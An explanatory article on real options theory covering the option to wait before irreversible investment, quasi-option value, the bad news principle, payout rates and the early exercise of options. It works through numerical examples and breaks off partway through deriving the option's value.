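# When to stop waiting: optimal exercise timing in real options theory and the cost of delay

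## The option to wait: a worked example

Real options theory, a part of economics and finance, studies decisions that a person or firm can postpone but cannot reverse. Anyone facing such a decision has a valuable option to wait, which means they can take the irreversible action later or never. Economists developed the theory to work out when firms should build factories or develop oil fields, and when governments should allow building in a forest or a wetland. These options are called "real" to distinguish them from options traded on financial markets, though much of the same mathematics applies to both. The central question is when keeping the option stops being worth the cost of delay.

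In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck illustrates the option to wait with a small example. A firm can build a widget factory instantly for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. The firm can build now, or wait a year to see the price and then decide.

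### Building now and building later

To compare the two plans, the firm has to put money from different years on one scale. Discounting does this. A dollar in hand today earns interest, so a dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar now; at a rate of 10 percent, $100 due in a year is worth $100/1.1, or about $91. A payment of $100 every year for ever, starting next year, is worth $1,000 today, because $1,000 in the bank at 10 percent pays out exactly $100 a year. (Pindyck uses the interest rate on riskless loans, on the assumption that the firm's owners can diversify away the risk in the widget price.)

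The net present value (NPV) of an action taken at a given date is the discounted value of what it brings in, minus its cost. Suppose the firm builds the factory now. It sells one widget for $100 this year. From next year on, the price will be either $150 or $50, which averages $100, and the expected revenue from those later years is worth $1,000 today. The factory is therefore worth $1,100 and costs $800, so the NPV is $300.

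Business schools usually teach students to invest if the NPV is positive, and by that rule the firm should build. When Patricia Ryan of Colorado State University surveyed 205 chief financial officers of Fortune 1,000 firms in 2002, 96 percent said they used NPV and 11.4 percent said they used real options, according to the magazine CFO.

Suppose the firm waits, and builds next year only if the price has gone up. If it has, the firm pays $800 for a factory then worth $1,650 (a $150 widget immediately, and $1,500 for all the later ones), a gain of $850. If the price has gone down, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build and gains nothing. The expected gain is half of $850, or $425, which is $386 when discounted by one year. The table shows both plans in today's money, with each uncertain item multiplied by its probability of one half.

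| | Build now | Wait, and build only if the price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the factory | −$800 | −$364 |
| This year's widget | +$100 | $0 |
| Later widgets, if the price rises | +$750 | +$750 |
| Later widgets, if the price falls | +$250 | $0 |
| NPV | $300 | $386 |

Waiting is better by $86, even though building now has a healthy positive NPV.

The $86 gain from waiting combines one loss and two savings. The firm loses this year's widget, worth $100, but saves $73 in interest by keeping its $800 for another year. With only these two effects, waiting would be worse than building now, and a firm that committed today to build next year whatever happened would have a plan worth only $273. But a firm that waits without committing can decide not to build. In the bad case, it avoids paying $800 for something worth $550, and half of that $250 loss, discounted, is $114. Subtracting the $100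 from the two savings gives the $86, give or take a dollar of rounding.

Waiting is better even for a firm that is indifferent to risk, since the calculation uses plain averages with no penalty for risk. Pindyck also considers a firm that removes all its price risk by selling its widgets in advance on a futures market. Its NPV from building now would still be $300, and it would still do better to wait.

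### Irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can recover its cost by undoing it. If the firm could return the factory next year for a full refund, it would build today, collect $100 for the first widget and return the factory if the price fell. That plan is worth $414, more than the $386 from waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) state more generally that waiting would have no value if the investor were always certain to recover the cost.

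Full refunds are rare. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. The owner could sell it to another steel company, but when steel demand is low, that company would not want it much either. Money spent on advertising cannot be recovered. Even office computers and trucks, which any business could use, sell for well below their purchase price when nearly new, so buying them is partly irreversible. Hiring is also partly irreversible where training and dismissal are expensive. In the widget example, a partial refund would make building now the better plan only if the firm could get back more than $740 of its $800.

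### The factory as a call option

Pindyck uses an idea from finance to explain what went wrong with the usual rule. A call option is a right, usually for a limited time, to pay a fixed price and receive an asset such as a share of stock. Exercising the option means using that right, which ends it. If the share rises above the fixed price, the holder exercises the option and gains the difference. If it falls, the holder does nothing and loses only what the option cost.

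The widget firm is in the same position. It has the right to pay $800 for a factory that will be worth either $1,650 or $550 next year. That right is worth $386 today, so an outsider should be willing to pay that much to take the firm's place. Firms get such rights from patents and land, and also from know-how, reputation or a market position that lets them do what others cannot. Pindyck thinks these unexercised options make up a substantial part of most firms' market value.

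Building the factory today uses up the option to build it next year. The full cost of building today is therefore the $800 the firm pays plus the $386 option it gives up, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. The $386 is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative. The firm cannot both build now and keep the choice of whether to build next year, so including the $386 is not double counting, even though that value comes from a factory the firm may build later. The result is the same as comparing the $386 option with the $300 gain from building today, which is $1,100 minus $800.

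Because the firm's opportunity resembles a financial option, the $386 can also be derived by the method option traders use. Suppose an investor buys the firm's option and also borrows 8.5 widgets, sells them for $850, and promises to return them in a year. If the price rises, replacing the widgets costs $1,275, but the option pays $850. If it falls, replacing them costs $425 and the option pays nothing. Either way the investor pays a net $425. The lender of the widgets will also want $85, or 10 percent of their value, because their price is not expected to rise on average and the lender could have earned interest instead. The investor therefore owes $510 next year, whatever happens to the price. A riskless debt should carry the riskless rate, so the investor must have raised $510/1.1, or $464, today. Selling the widgets brought in $850, so the option must have cost the remaining $386.

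### Where the answer flips

The usual rule is right when the choice is now or never. If the firm must build today or lose the chance, there is no option value to add to the $800, and an NPV of $300 is a good reason to build. Some real decisions are like this, or nearly so, such as when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

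The arithmetic of NPV is also valid in the other cases, but a yes-or-no test on a single date is the wrong way to apply it. "Build now" and "build next year if the price rises" are competing projects, and a firm that calculates the NPV of each and picks the larger will get the right answer.

With everything else fixed, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about $642. Building now is worth $1,100 minus the cost. Waiting is worth half the difference between $1,650 and the cost, discounted by one year. At a cost of about $642, both options are worth $458. A cheaper factory makes waiting less valuable because the firm saves less interest by holding on to its money and has a smaller loss to avoid if the price falls. At $642, these two benefits add up to the $100 widget the firm gives up by waiting.

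We can also keep the cost at $800 and vary the odds. If q is the probability of the high price, building now is worth 1,000q − 200 dollars and waiting is worth about 773q, so the firm should build at once only if q is above 0.88. With an 80 percent chance of the high price, building now has an NPV of $600 on an outlay of $800, but the firm should still wait, because waiting is worth $618. The usual rule also misleads when the odds are low. With a 10 percent chance of the high price, building now would lose $100 on average, and a manager might write the project off even though the right to build is worth $77.

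The example is artificial because all the uncertainty disappears after one year. Pindyck notes that the price could keep changing, for example from $150 to $225 or $75, and that the firm could work back from the later years by the same method, though with messier algebra. Uncertainty about exchange rates, the cost of materials or whether the government will withdraw a subsidy would give the firm the same reason to wait, as long as it cannot undo the investment.

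### A short history

Early work on this idea was about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop land whose value in its natural state is still uncertain. Development is irreversible, while preservation lets society choose later, when people will know more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. If the widget firm makes this mistake and replaces the possible $150 or $50 with a certain $100, waiting appears to be worth $273 instead of $386, so the firm builds now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,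 counted himself among the generations of cost-benefit analysts who had made the same mistake.

Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, came to the subject through business cycles, wanting to know why investment fluctuates so sharply. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), published in a journal in 1983, describes the right to build as a call option that the investor can exercise at any time, at a price that rises with delay. It also gives a rule of thumb, which is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the widget factory, delay costs $27 (the lost widget less the interest saved). The chance of a mistake is one half and its size is $250, or $227 in today's money, so the expected loss is $114. The firm should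 wait, and the difference is again $86. The size of the possible good news does not affect the decision, a result economists call the bad news principle. On Bernanke's account, an event with unclear consequences, such as the formation of an energy cartel, can make many investors hold back at once until the consequences become clear.

McDonald and Siegel (1986) replaced the single year of uncertainty with a project value that changes continuously, with no date at which the uncertainty is resolved. Their opening example is a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal, but it cannot repair the ecology after building it, so the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before work begins. McDonald and Siegel derived a formula for that margin and found that, under ordinary assumptions, it can be right to wait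 until the benefits are twice the costs.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) then gathered this work into *Investment under Uncertainty*, which became the field's standard reference. Traeger (2013) recounts in *What's the Option?* that the environmental and financial versions of the idea had developed separately until that book appeared. Building on a correction by other economists, Traeger shows that the two are related but distinct, whereas Fisher had argued that they were formally the same. The environmental version, called quasi-option value, measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while the financial version measures the net gain from waiting.

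In all these problems, the decision-maker who waits also bears the losses from delay and gains from the better choice. An AI assistant that delays an irreversible step because it is unsure what its user wants is keeping the option open for someone else, and it is a separate question whether the same rules can determine when it should stop waiting.

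## When waiting is worth anything

Before working out how much an option to wait is worth, a decision-maker can check whether it is worth anything, by asking three questions:

1. Is the action at least partly irreversible?
2. Is it possible to postpone it?
3. Could something learned in the meantime change the choice?

If any answer is no, there is no reason to wait for information.

The widget firm should build at once if it can get a full refund, because it can then learn next year's price without delaying construction. It should also build at once if it must build today or never, because it could not use next year's price to make a later decision. Most cases fall between these two. Pindyck notes that irreversibility affects the decision less when there is less time to delay, or when delay costs more.

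Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. Nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions, which is a reason to wait for better science. But if the warming is real, it continues during the wait and may be irreversible too.

### Information that could change the choice

If the low price next year were $80 instead of $50, the factory would be worth $880 at that price, more than its $800 cost, so the firm would build whether the price rose or fell. Building now is worth $450 and waiting is worth $423. The firm is just as uncertain about whether the price will rise, and it would still find out by waiting, but the answer wouldn't change its decision, so delay would only lose it $27.

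The news could change the choice only if the low price were below about $73, the price at which the factory is worth what it costs. Even then, waiting might not be worthwhile. At a low price of $70, a firm that had waited would avoid paying $800 for a factory worth $770. Half of that $30, discounted, is about $14, which is less than the $27 the firm loses by waiting. So if the answer to all three questions is yes, waiting is worth considering, but the firm still has to calculate whether the gain exceeds the loss.

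The timing of the information also matters. Bernanke separates what an investor can learn by waiting from what the investor will learn only after investing. Not knowing the second makes an investment risky, but it is no reason to delay. If a firm doesn't know what widgets will sell for in thirty years, and will know no more next year, it gains nothing by waiting until then.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the California coast, where finding out whether there is enough to be worth extracting may require exploratory drilling. The chance to learn is then a reason to do some of the development now. If the widget firm could discover next year's price only by making widgets, waiting would be worth $273 and the firm should build. Fisher and Hanemann think this is unusual in environmental decisions, where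 the main uncertainty is often about the value of what development would destroy. Biologists can, for example, study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing.

Delay can also be profitable for reasons unrelated to learning. If the factory had no widget to sell this year, building now would be worth $200, while committing now to build in a year would be worth $273, because the firm would earn a year's interest on its $800. The three questions are only about waiting for information.

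### The bad news principle

The size of the possible good news does not affect whether to wait, which is Bernanke's bad news principle. The table shows the widget firm's decision for different pairs of equally likely prices next year.

| High price | Low price | Build now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $50 | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| $200 | $50 | $550 | $636 | $86 |
| $150 | $25 | $175 | $386 | $211 |
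| $200 | $25 | $425 | $636 | $211 |

Raising the high price from $150 to $200 adds $250 to the value of each plan, because the firm has a factory in the high-price case either way. Cutting the low price from $50 to $25 reduces the value of building now by $125 but doesn't change the value of waiting, because a firm that waits doesn't build at either of those prices.

In the last row, both changes happen together. The project's NPV is $425 instead of $300, yet the firm has more reason to wait. Bernanke notes that a project with a very large NPV can be worth postponing while one with a small NPV is worth starting at once. If widgets will sell for either $1,000 or $25, building now has an NPV of $4,425, but the firm should wait. If they will sell for either $80 or $70, building now has an NPV of $50, and the firm should build now.

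The principle applies only to how good the good news is. The likelihood of good news still matters, because better odds of a high price mean worse odds of a low one, which weakens the case for waiting. The good outcome must also be good enough for the firm to build.

Bernanke took the principle to mean that people wait out of caution, to avoid a mistake. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke’s “Bad News Principle”*, interprets it differently. In the original example, the revenue that follows a price rise is worth $750 today under either plan, so it cancels out of the comparison. A firm that waits gives up $350 of other revenue, made up of $100 from this year's widget and an expected $250 from the years of low prices. But waiting also reduces the present value of its expected building cost from $800 to $364. This saves $436, which is again $86 more than the firm gives up.

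In Maoz's more general model, profits keep moving up and down, and the firm should enter a market at once if

E > (1 − B) × I.

Here I is the cost of entry, E is the present value of the profits the firm would earn before profit next rises above its current level, and B is the average discount factor for money received at that moment (counted as zero if the moment never comes). For the widget factory, E is $350 and B is one half divided by 1.1, or about 0.45. The right-hand side is therefore $436, which is more than E, so the firm should wait.

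Dixit, Pindyck and a co-author described the choice as between a larger net benefit and an earlier one. Maoz objects that when an investment yields a stream of profits, the firm gets the larger benefit whether it invests now or waits, so the real trade-off is between losing some profit and lowering the present value of the cost. The sums are the same as Bernanke's, but this framing makes it easier to see the effect of a regulation that reduces only high profits, such as a price ceiling. If the regulation takes effect only above the profit level at which a firm should enter, it makes the investment less valuable without changing that level. A $120 cap on the price of widgets would cut the values of investing now and of waiting by $150 each and leave the gain from waiting at $86.

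### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value, environmental economists' measure of what learning adds, is easy to confuse with the gain from waiting. An invented example shows the difference. A government owns a wild valley and can develop it now, develop it later or leave it alone. Amounts are present values in millions of dollars, relative to leaving the valley wild for good. Developing now brings in 12 during the first period. In the second period, a developed valley will be worth either 60 more or 40 less than a wild one, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find there. They will report before the second period begins.

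| Plan | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Never develop | 0 |
| Develop now | 22 |
| Commit now to developing in the second period | 10 |
| Wait for the report, then choose | 30 |

A planner who makes the mistake Henry described replaces the uncertain future values with their averages. This planner sees no benefit in the report, compares 22 with 10, and develops the valley now. Quasi-option value, as Arrow and Fisher defined it, corrects this mistake. It is the value of leaving the valley wild for now if the planner will learn something, minus the value of doing so if the planner won't, which is 30 − 10, or 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe it as a shadow tax on development. A tax of 20 would reduce the value of developing now from 22 to 2, which is less than 10, so the planner would rightly wait.

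Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when the government is free to wait, minus the value of the best plan when it must choose now or never, which is 30 − 22, or 8. In this example, quasi-option value is the gain from learning before subtracting the cost of delay, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what remains after subtracting it. That cost is the 12 that the government forgoes in the first period. For the widget factory, quasi-option value is $114, Dixit and Pindyck's option value is $86, and the difference is $27, allowing for rounding. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives the two values as $227 and $173 for a factory with all the prices and costs doubled.

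If developing now brought in 25 in the first period instead of 12, it would be worth 35, more than the 30 from waiting, so the government should develop now. Dixit and Pindyck's option value would fall to zero, but quasi-option value would still be 20, because the report would be just as useful to a government that did wait. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accuse the economist Freeman of confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, and point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

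The opposite mistake is to compare quasi-option value with the whole NPV of developing now. In the original example, the planner would compare 20 with 22 and wrongly develop the valley. Traeger shows that the planner must first add the simple option value to the quasi-option value. Simple option value is his term for the value of being able to develop later even without learning anything. Here it is 10, which brings the total to 30, so waiting is better than developing now for 22.

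Dixit and Pindyck's measure can also be the larger one. If developing early lost 5 in the first period, developing now would be worth 5 and their option value would be 25, since it also includes the benefit of avoiding that loss. Fisher argued that the two measures are equal by cancelling the first-period benefits. This is valid if the planner would wait with or without the report, but in the original example the planner who expects to learn nothing develops now. Mensink and Requate later showed that the measures are equal only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point.

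In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information. The value of information is what the report adds when the government is free to make its best choice in the first period, with or without the report. That is 8 in the original example, and zero if early development brings in 25, because the government then develops now anyway. Quasi-option value is 20 in both cases because it assumes the government waits. Hanemann also warns that some of these conclusions change if the government can develop part of the valley.

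In *Option Value* (1989), Fisher and Hanemann used a partly hypothetical case to calculate the quasi-option value of preserving a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to produce perennial corn, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preservation would bring any future benefit. Expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

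A planner who already compares developing now with waiting and choosing later doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value. The OECD chapter warns against adding it to a list of a forest's benefits, alongside timber or recreation. In the valley, the 30 from waiting already includes the 20, so adding the 20 would count the benefit of learning twice.

### Partly reversible actions

Being able to recover some of the cost makes waiting less valuable, but only if the decision-maker would use that option. If the price falls to $50, the widget factory is still worth $550 to its owner. The owner would refuse an offer of $500, so the offer wouldn't change the gain from waiting. Above $550, each extra dollar of resale value reduces that gain by about 45 cents (half a dollar, discounted by a year). The gain is $64 at a resale value of $600, $18 at $700, and zero at about $740.

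*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) cites estimates that firms can recover 87 percent of the cost of capital in US manufacturing as a whole, but only 28 percent in aerospace. If the widget firm could sell its $800 factory for 87 percent of its cost, the gain from waiting would fall from $86 to $20. At 28 percent, the firm would keep the factory and the gain would still be $86.

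The widget price changes only once, but when prices keep changing, even a small loss on resale can matter a great deal. Davis and Cairns model a project that costs $1 million and produces 10 million units a year, with an interest rate of 10 percent and no running costs. If the firm can always get a full refund, it should open whenever the price is above 1 cent a unit and close whenever it is below. If it can recover only 98 percent, it should wait for 1.2 cents before opening and then stay open until the price falls to 0.8 cents. Otherwise, it could take the 2 percent loss again and again as the price hovers around 1 cent.

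### Fully reversible actions

Davis and Cairns dispute Dixit and Pindyck's claim that the usual NPV rule is valid if an investment is reversible. In their example, expected price growth makes a project's NPV positive at any price above a tenth of a cent. At that price, the project would earn only $10,000 a year, while the $1 million invested in it could earn $100,000 a year in interest. A firm that can invest and withdraw freely should leave the money in the bank until the project earns more than $100,000 a year.

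The rule for a fully reversible investment is to invest when current revenue covers the current cost of capital (interest plus any depreciation) and to withdraw when it doesn't. The firm needs no forecast, and uncertainty about future prices doesn't affect its decision.

With a full refund, the widget firm is in effect renting its factory for $73 a year, the present value of the interest on $800. That is less than the $100 it gets for this year's widget, so it should build. If this year's widget sold for only $60, the firm should wait even with a full refund, because it would pay $73 to earn $60.

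## What waiting costs

A year's delay costs the widget firm a net $27, much less than the $114 the firm gains from being able to avoid a bad investment. In other projects, delay can cost much more or nothing. A holder who loses nothing by waiting may never have a reason to act.

### The payout rate

The owner of a share of stock receives dividends and gains when its price rises. Someone with a call option on the share also gains when the price rises but gets no dividends. Pindyck compares the option holder to someone who has the right to buy an apartment building at a fixed price but doesn't collect the rent, which goes to the building's owner.

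The payout rate, written δ, is the yearly return, as a share of project value, that the owner of the project gets and the holder of the option forgoes. If investors require a total return of μ a year from projects with this much risk, and they expect the project's value to grow at a rate of α, then

δ = μ − α.

Suppose investors require an 8 percent annual return on an apartment building and expect its value to rise by 3 percent a year. The other 5 percent has to come from rent, so δ is 5 percent.

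For the widget factory, δ is 10 percent. The factory is worth $1,100 today, and next year it will be worth $1,650 or $550, which averages $1,100. Its value isn't expected to grow, so the whole 10 percent return comes from selling widgets. The $100 from selling this year's widget would grow to $110 in the bank by next year, which is 10 percent of $1,100.

If V is the project's value, I is its cost and r is the interest rate, a year's delay costs about

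δV − rI.

While it waits, the firm gives up the project's payout but earns interest on its money. For the factory, the net loss is the $110 payout minus $80 in interest, or $30 in next year's money, which is the same $27 in today's money.

Only the first term grows with the value of the project. If every widget price in the example doubled, the factory would be worth $2,200 and a year's delay would cost $127. The factory would still be worth $1,100 at the lower price, so the risk of that price would be no reason to wait, and the firm should build at once. When the payout rate is positive, waiting costs more as the project becomes more valuable, and at some value the firm should stop waiting and build.

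### When waiting costs nothing

If δ is zero, the first term disappears, so delay saves interest and costs nothing, however valuable the project is. In *Theory of Rational Option Pricing*, Merton (1973) likewise showed that nobody should exercise a call option on a share before it expires if the share pays no dividend.

Suppose a share sells for $150, and an investor has the right to buy it for $100 at any time in the next year. The interest rate is 10 percent. Exercising now and selling the share would make the investor $50. The investor could instead keep the option, borrow a share and sell that for $150 (this is called selling short). The investor then puts $91 of the proceeds in the bank, where it will grow to $100 in a year, and keeps $59.

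A year later the investor has to return a share. If the price is above $100, the investor uses the $100 in the bank to exercise the option and hands over the share. If the price has fallen to $70, the investor buys a share in the market and has $30 left over. Whatever the price, the investor is at least $9 better off than by exercising early. Someone who wants to own the share should wait too, because the $100 can earn interest in the meantime and the share pays no dividend.

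A dividend can make exercising immediately the better choice. If the share pays $15 at the end of the year, the investor who borrowed it must pay that to the lender. This costs about $14 in today's money and cuts the $59 to $45. Exercising for $50 is then better, unless the protection against a price below $100 is worth more than about $5.

The holder of an option with an expiry date must decide by that date whether to exercise it. Many real options have no such date, and with δ at zero their holder would never act. Samuelson (1965), in *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, considered perpetual warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price for ever. If the share pays no dividend, and investors expect the same return from the warrant as from the share, then the warrant must be worth as much as the share. The holder can put off paying for so long that the present value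 of the fixed price is negligible. At 10 percent interest, $100 due in fifty years is worth 85 cents today.

Samuelson called this result paradoxical, and it did not fit the market. Perpetual warrants on the investment company Tri-Continental sold for less than the equivalent shares, and some holders were continually converting theirs. Dividends can explain both facts. When the share price is many times the exercise price, the warrant is almost the same investment as the share, except that only the share pays a dividend. The holder should therefore convert above some finite price.

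If a project's payout rate is zero, its owner gains only from growth in its value. The holder of a perpetual option on the project gains from that growth too, so delay forfeits no income. Zero payout rates are rare outside finance. A factory is valuable only because it will eventually earn something, and once it could be earning, delay has a cost.

### When waiting costs a great deal

At the other extreme, a very high payout rate makes the option to wait almost worthless. If the total return μ is fixed, a higher payout rate means that the project's value grows more slowly, so the holder has less to gain by waiting. If the payout rate exceeds μ, the value is expected to shrink.

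McDonald and Siegel calculated what the right to invest is worth when a project's value equals its cost, so that investing today has an NPV of zero. In the cases below, the interest rate is 2 percent, investors are indifferent to risk, and the volatility of the project's value is about 14 percent.

| Expected change in project value per year | Payout rate | Value of the option, per dollar of project cost |
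|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 25 cents |
| −5% | 7% | 6.3 cents |
| −25% | 27% | 1.4 cents |

As the payout rate rises without limit, the value of this option falls to zero. The choice is then effectively to invest now or never, so the usual NPV rule applies again.

### The forms the cost takes

Forgone income is the simplest cost of delay, but an option holder can lose by waiting in other ways. The next table changes one thing at a time in the original widget example and gives the point at which the firm should stop waiting and build.

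| Change to the example | Build now if it exceeds |
|---|---|
| This year's widget sells for a higher price | $186 |
| A factory built next year is worth less than one already running, by some percentage | 11.5% |
| The opportunity may disappear before next year | 22% chance |
| The firm must pay a fee today to keep the right to build | $86 |

Decay, the second row, is common where an advantage is temporary. McDonald and Siegel describe a firm with a strong position in an industry that others need time to enter, and an innovator whose competitors will learn to copy its product by taking it apart. In both cases, much of the profit goes to whoever sells early. The payout rate, δ, already includes this loss. If the required return is 10 percent and the value of the project is expected to fall by 5 percent a year, δ is 15 percent.

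The fee in the last row could be rent on an empty site or the cost of renewing a patent. Unlike a project's payout, the fee need not rise with the project's value, and it can be a reason to give up the option as well as to exercise it. When the chance of the high widget price is only 10 percent, building now loses money, but the right to build is worth $77. A firm that has to pay $80 to keep that right should give it up.

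### The chance that the opportunity disappears

The third row of the table is an expiry hazard, the chance per period that the opportunity disappears before anyone uses it. McDonald and Siegel's innovator faces this hazard because someone else may release a better or cheaper version of the product while the innovator waits.

If the widget firm has a 10 percent chance of losing its opportunity during the year, waiting is worth 90 percent of $386, or $348. The firm would get the same answer by ignoring the hazard and discounting the expected $425 gain at 22 percent instead of 10 percent. Over longer periods, both effects compound in the same way. With a hazard of λ a year, the chance that the opportunity still exists after t years is e^(−λt). A dollar received then is worth e^(−ρt) today, where ρ is the discount rate. Multiplying the two gives

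e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(ρ + λ)t),

so the holder can replace ρ with ρ + λ and otherwise solve the problem as if the opportunity were permanent.

This higher rate applies only while the firm waits, because the hazard can eliminate the right to build but not a factory that already exists. Each year of waiting therefore costs an extra λ(V − I), the chance of losing the opportunity multiplied by the NPV of investing.

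Comparing an expiry hazard to a higher discount rate can mislead, because a higher interest rate sometimes makes waiting more attractive. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed when he raises the interest rate. Delay then saves more interest without forgoing more income, so the firm should wait for a higher project value. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's expected growth fixed, so the payout rate rises with the interest rate and the firm should invest at a lower value. An expiry hazard works in this second way because it adds λ to both the discount rate and the payout rate.

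McDonald and Siegel point out that Merton found the opposite effect for shares in a company that might be wiped out, where the risk of ruin makes a call option more valuable. The results differ because in Merton's model, shareholders who might lose everything demand faster growth for as long as the company survives, and the option holder benefits from that growth. The widget firm gets no such compensation for the risk that its opportunity will disappear.

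The shortcut also assumes that the hazard is unrelated to the project's value. Suppose the widget firm has a 30 percent chance of losing its opportunity if the price rises, and no chance if the price falls. The average hazard is 15 percent, and if that applied in both cases, waiting would be worth $328. But the firm would build only if the price rose, which is when it faces the 30 percent risk. Waiting is therefore worth only $270, less than the $300 from building now, so the firm should build now. When others will seize an opportunity as soon as it looks good, the average hazard understates how urgent it is.

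### Early exercise without dividends

Merton assumed that an investor could borrow shares for free and raise money easily. Jensen and Pedersen (2016), in *Early Option Exercise*, asked what happens when borrowing shares and raising money are expensive. An investor who holds a call option and wants cash can sell the option, sell the share short as Merton suggested, or exercise. Selling the option is a poor choice if dealers bid less for it than exercise would bring in. The CFA Institute's summary of a later study in its *Financial Analysts Journal* reports that the best available bid is often below what exercise would bring in.

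Selling short can be a poor choice too. Lenders of shares charge a fee, and a fee of 10 percent a year on the $150 share costs the investor $15, as much as the dividend did. The investor also has to leave money with a broker as security, and that money might earn more elsewhere. If both alternatives are bad enough, exercising early is rational even though the share pays no dividend.

Trading costs alone give an investor no reason to prefer exercise, because exercising and selling the share incurs the same trading cost as selling a borrowed share. But trading costs can rule out selling the option, which leaves the investor to choose between exercising and an expensive hedge.

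Jensen and Pedersen show that the remaining costs act like a dividend yield of

L + ψ(m₁ + m₂),

where L is the fee for borrowing the share, ψ is the investor's extra cost of funds, and m₁ and m₂ are the fractions of the option's and the share's value that the investor must finance with their own capital. With L and ψ at 1 percent and fractions of 100 and 50 percent, the implied yield is 2.5 percent. In their example, with a volatility of 40 percent, that is enough to justify exercise three months before expiry if the share price is 67 percent above the exercise price. Ten days before expiry, 27 percent is enough.

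Investors exercise options early on a large scale. For US shares that paid no dividends, Jensen and Pedersen counted 1.8 billion option contracts exercised before expiry between 2003 and 2010, at a total exercise price of $36.3 billion. Market makers accounted for about half. Investors exercised an average of 0.17 percent of outstanding contracts a day on the shares that were cheapest to borrow, and 4.28 percent on the most expensive.

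The 2008 financial crisis provided a better test of cause and effect. For about three weeks that autumn, US regulators banned short sales of financial stocks. Early exercise rose for options on those stocks relative to options on other stocks, as we would expect if investors were exercising because they could not hedge.

Jensen and Pedersen calculated the lowest share price at which these costs could justify each early exercise. The actual price was above that level in 66 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the assumptions. The range was 86 to 98 percent for market makers and 41 to 67 percent for brokers' customers. The test is lenient because it assumes an investor with the highest costs, and the top figures come from deliberately generous estimates. It shows that most early exercises could have been rational, but not that each investor faced those costs.

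Some exceptions fit the theory in another way. In July 2010, market makers exercised many options on the lender AmeriCredit at a share price that seemed too low to justify exercise. General Motors had just agreed to buy the company for $24.50 a share, so the price had almost stopped moving. Waiting would reveal little more, so even a small holding cost was a good reason to exercise.

Unlike these investors, the owner of a real option often cannot sell the project short and may have no buyer for the right to undertake it. Pindyck gives the example of a new product unrelated to anything already on the market. No traded asset tracks its value, so the firm cannot infer the required return μ from market prices and has to choose a discount rate itself. Since δ is that rate minus expected growth, the firm's estimate of the cost of waiting depends on the rate it chooses.

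## Calculating the value at which to act

The widget firm has only two dates to compare, but a firm whose project keeps changing in value needs a trigger value, V*. This is the project value at which acting becomes at least as good as waiting. McDonald and Siegel's formula for V* requires only the project's cost, the interest rate, the payout rate and the volatility.

### A project whose value keeps changing

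McDonald and Siegel assume that the value of a project follows geometric Brownian motion. Over any short period, the value changes by some percentage, made up of steady expected growth and a random shock. The shocks follow a bell curve, and each is independent of the ones before it. In symbols,

dV = αV dt + σV dz,

where dV is the change in value, dt is the length of the period, α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility, and dz is the shock, which has a variance of dt.

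The firm knows the project's current value but not its future value. With a volatility of 20 percent, the value after one year will be within roughly 20 percent of its expected level about two-thirds of the time. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches about 40 percent after four years.

The option in this model never expires, and the probabilities of future values depend only on the current value. The stopping rule is therefore a single value at which to build, and it stays the same over time. If a firm should build at $200 today, it should also build at $200 in ten years if it is still waiting.

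### The value of the option during the wait

Suppose a project costs $100, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 percent, and the volatility is 20 percent. Investors are indifferent to risk, so they require a return of only 4 percent. The payout provides all of that, so expected growth is zero.

An unused option pays no income, so its holder can gain only if the option becomes more valuable. Its value must therefore be expected to grow 4 percent a year. This is possible even though the project has no expected growth, because the option gains more when the project's value rises than it loses when the value falls. With these numbers, the option is worth V²/400, or $25 when the project is worth $100. If the project is equally likely to be worth $120 or $80 a year later, the option will be worth $36 or $16. The average is $26, 4 percent more than $25.

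To find the option's value in general, call it F. Let F′ be its slope, the number of dollars the option gains per dollar of gain in the project, and let F″ be the rate at which that slope changes. While the firm waits,

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ = rF.

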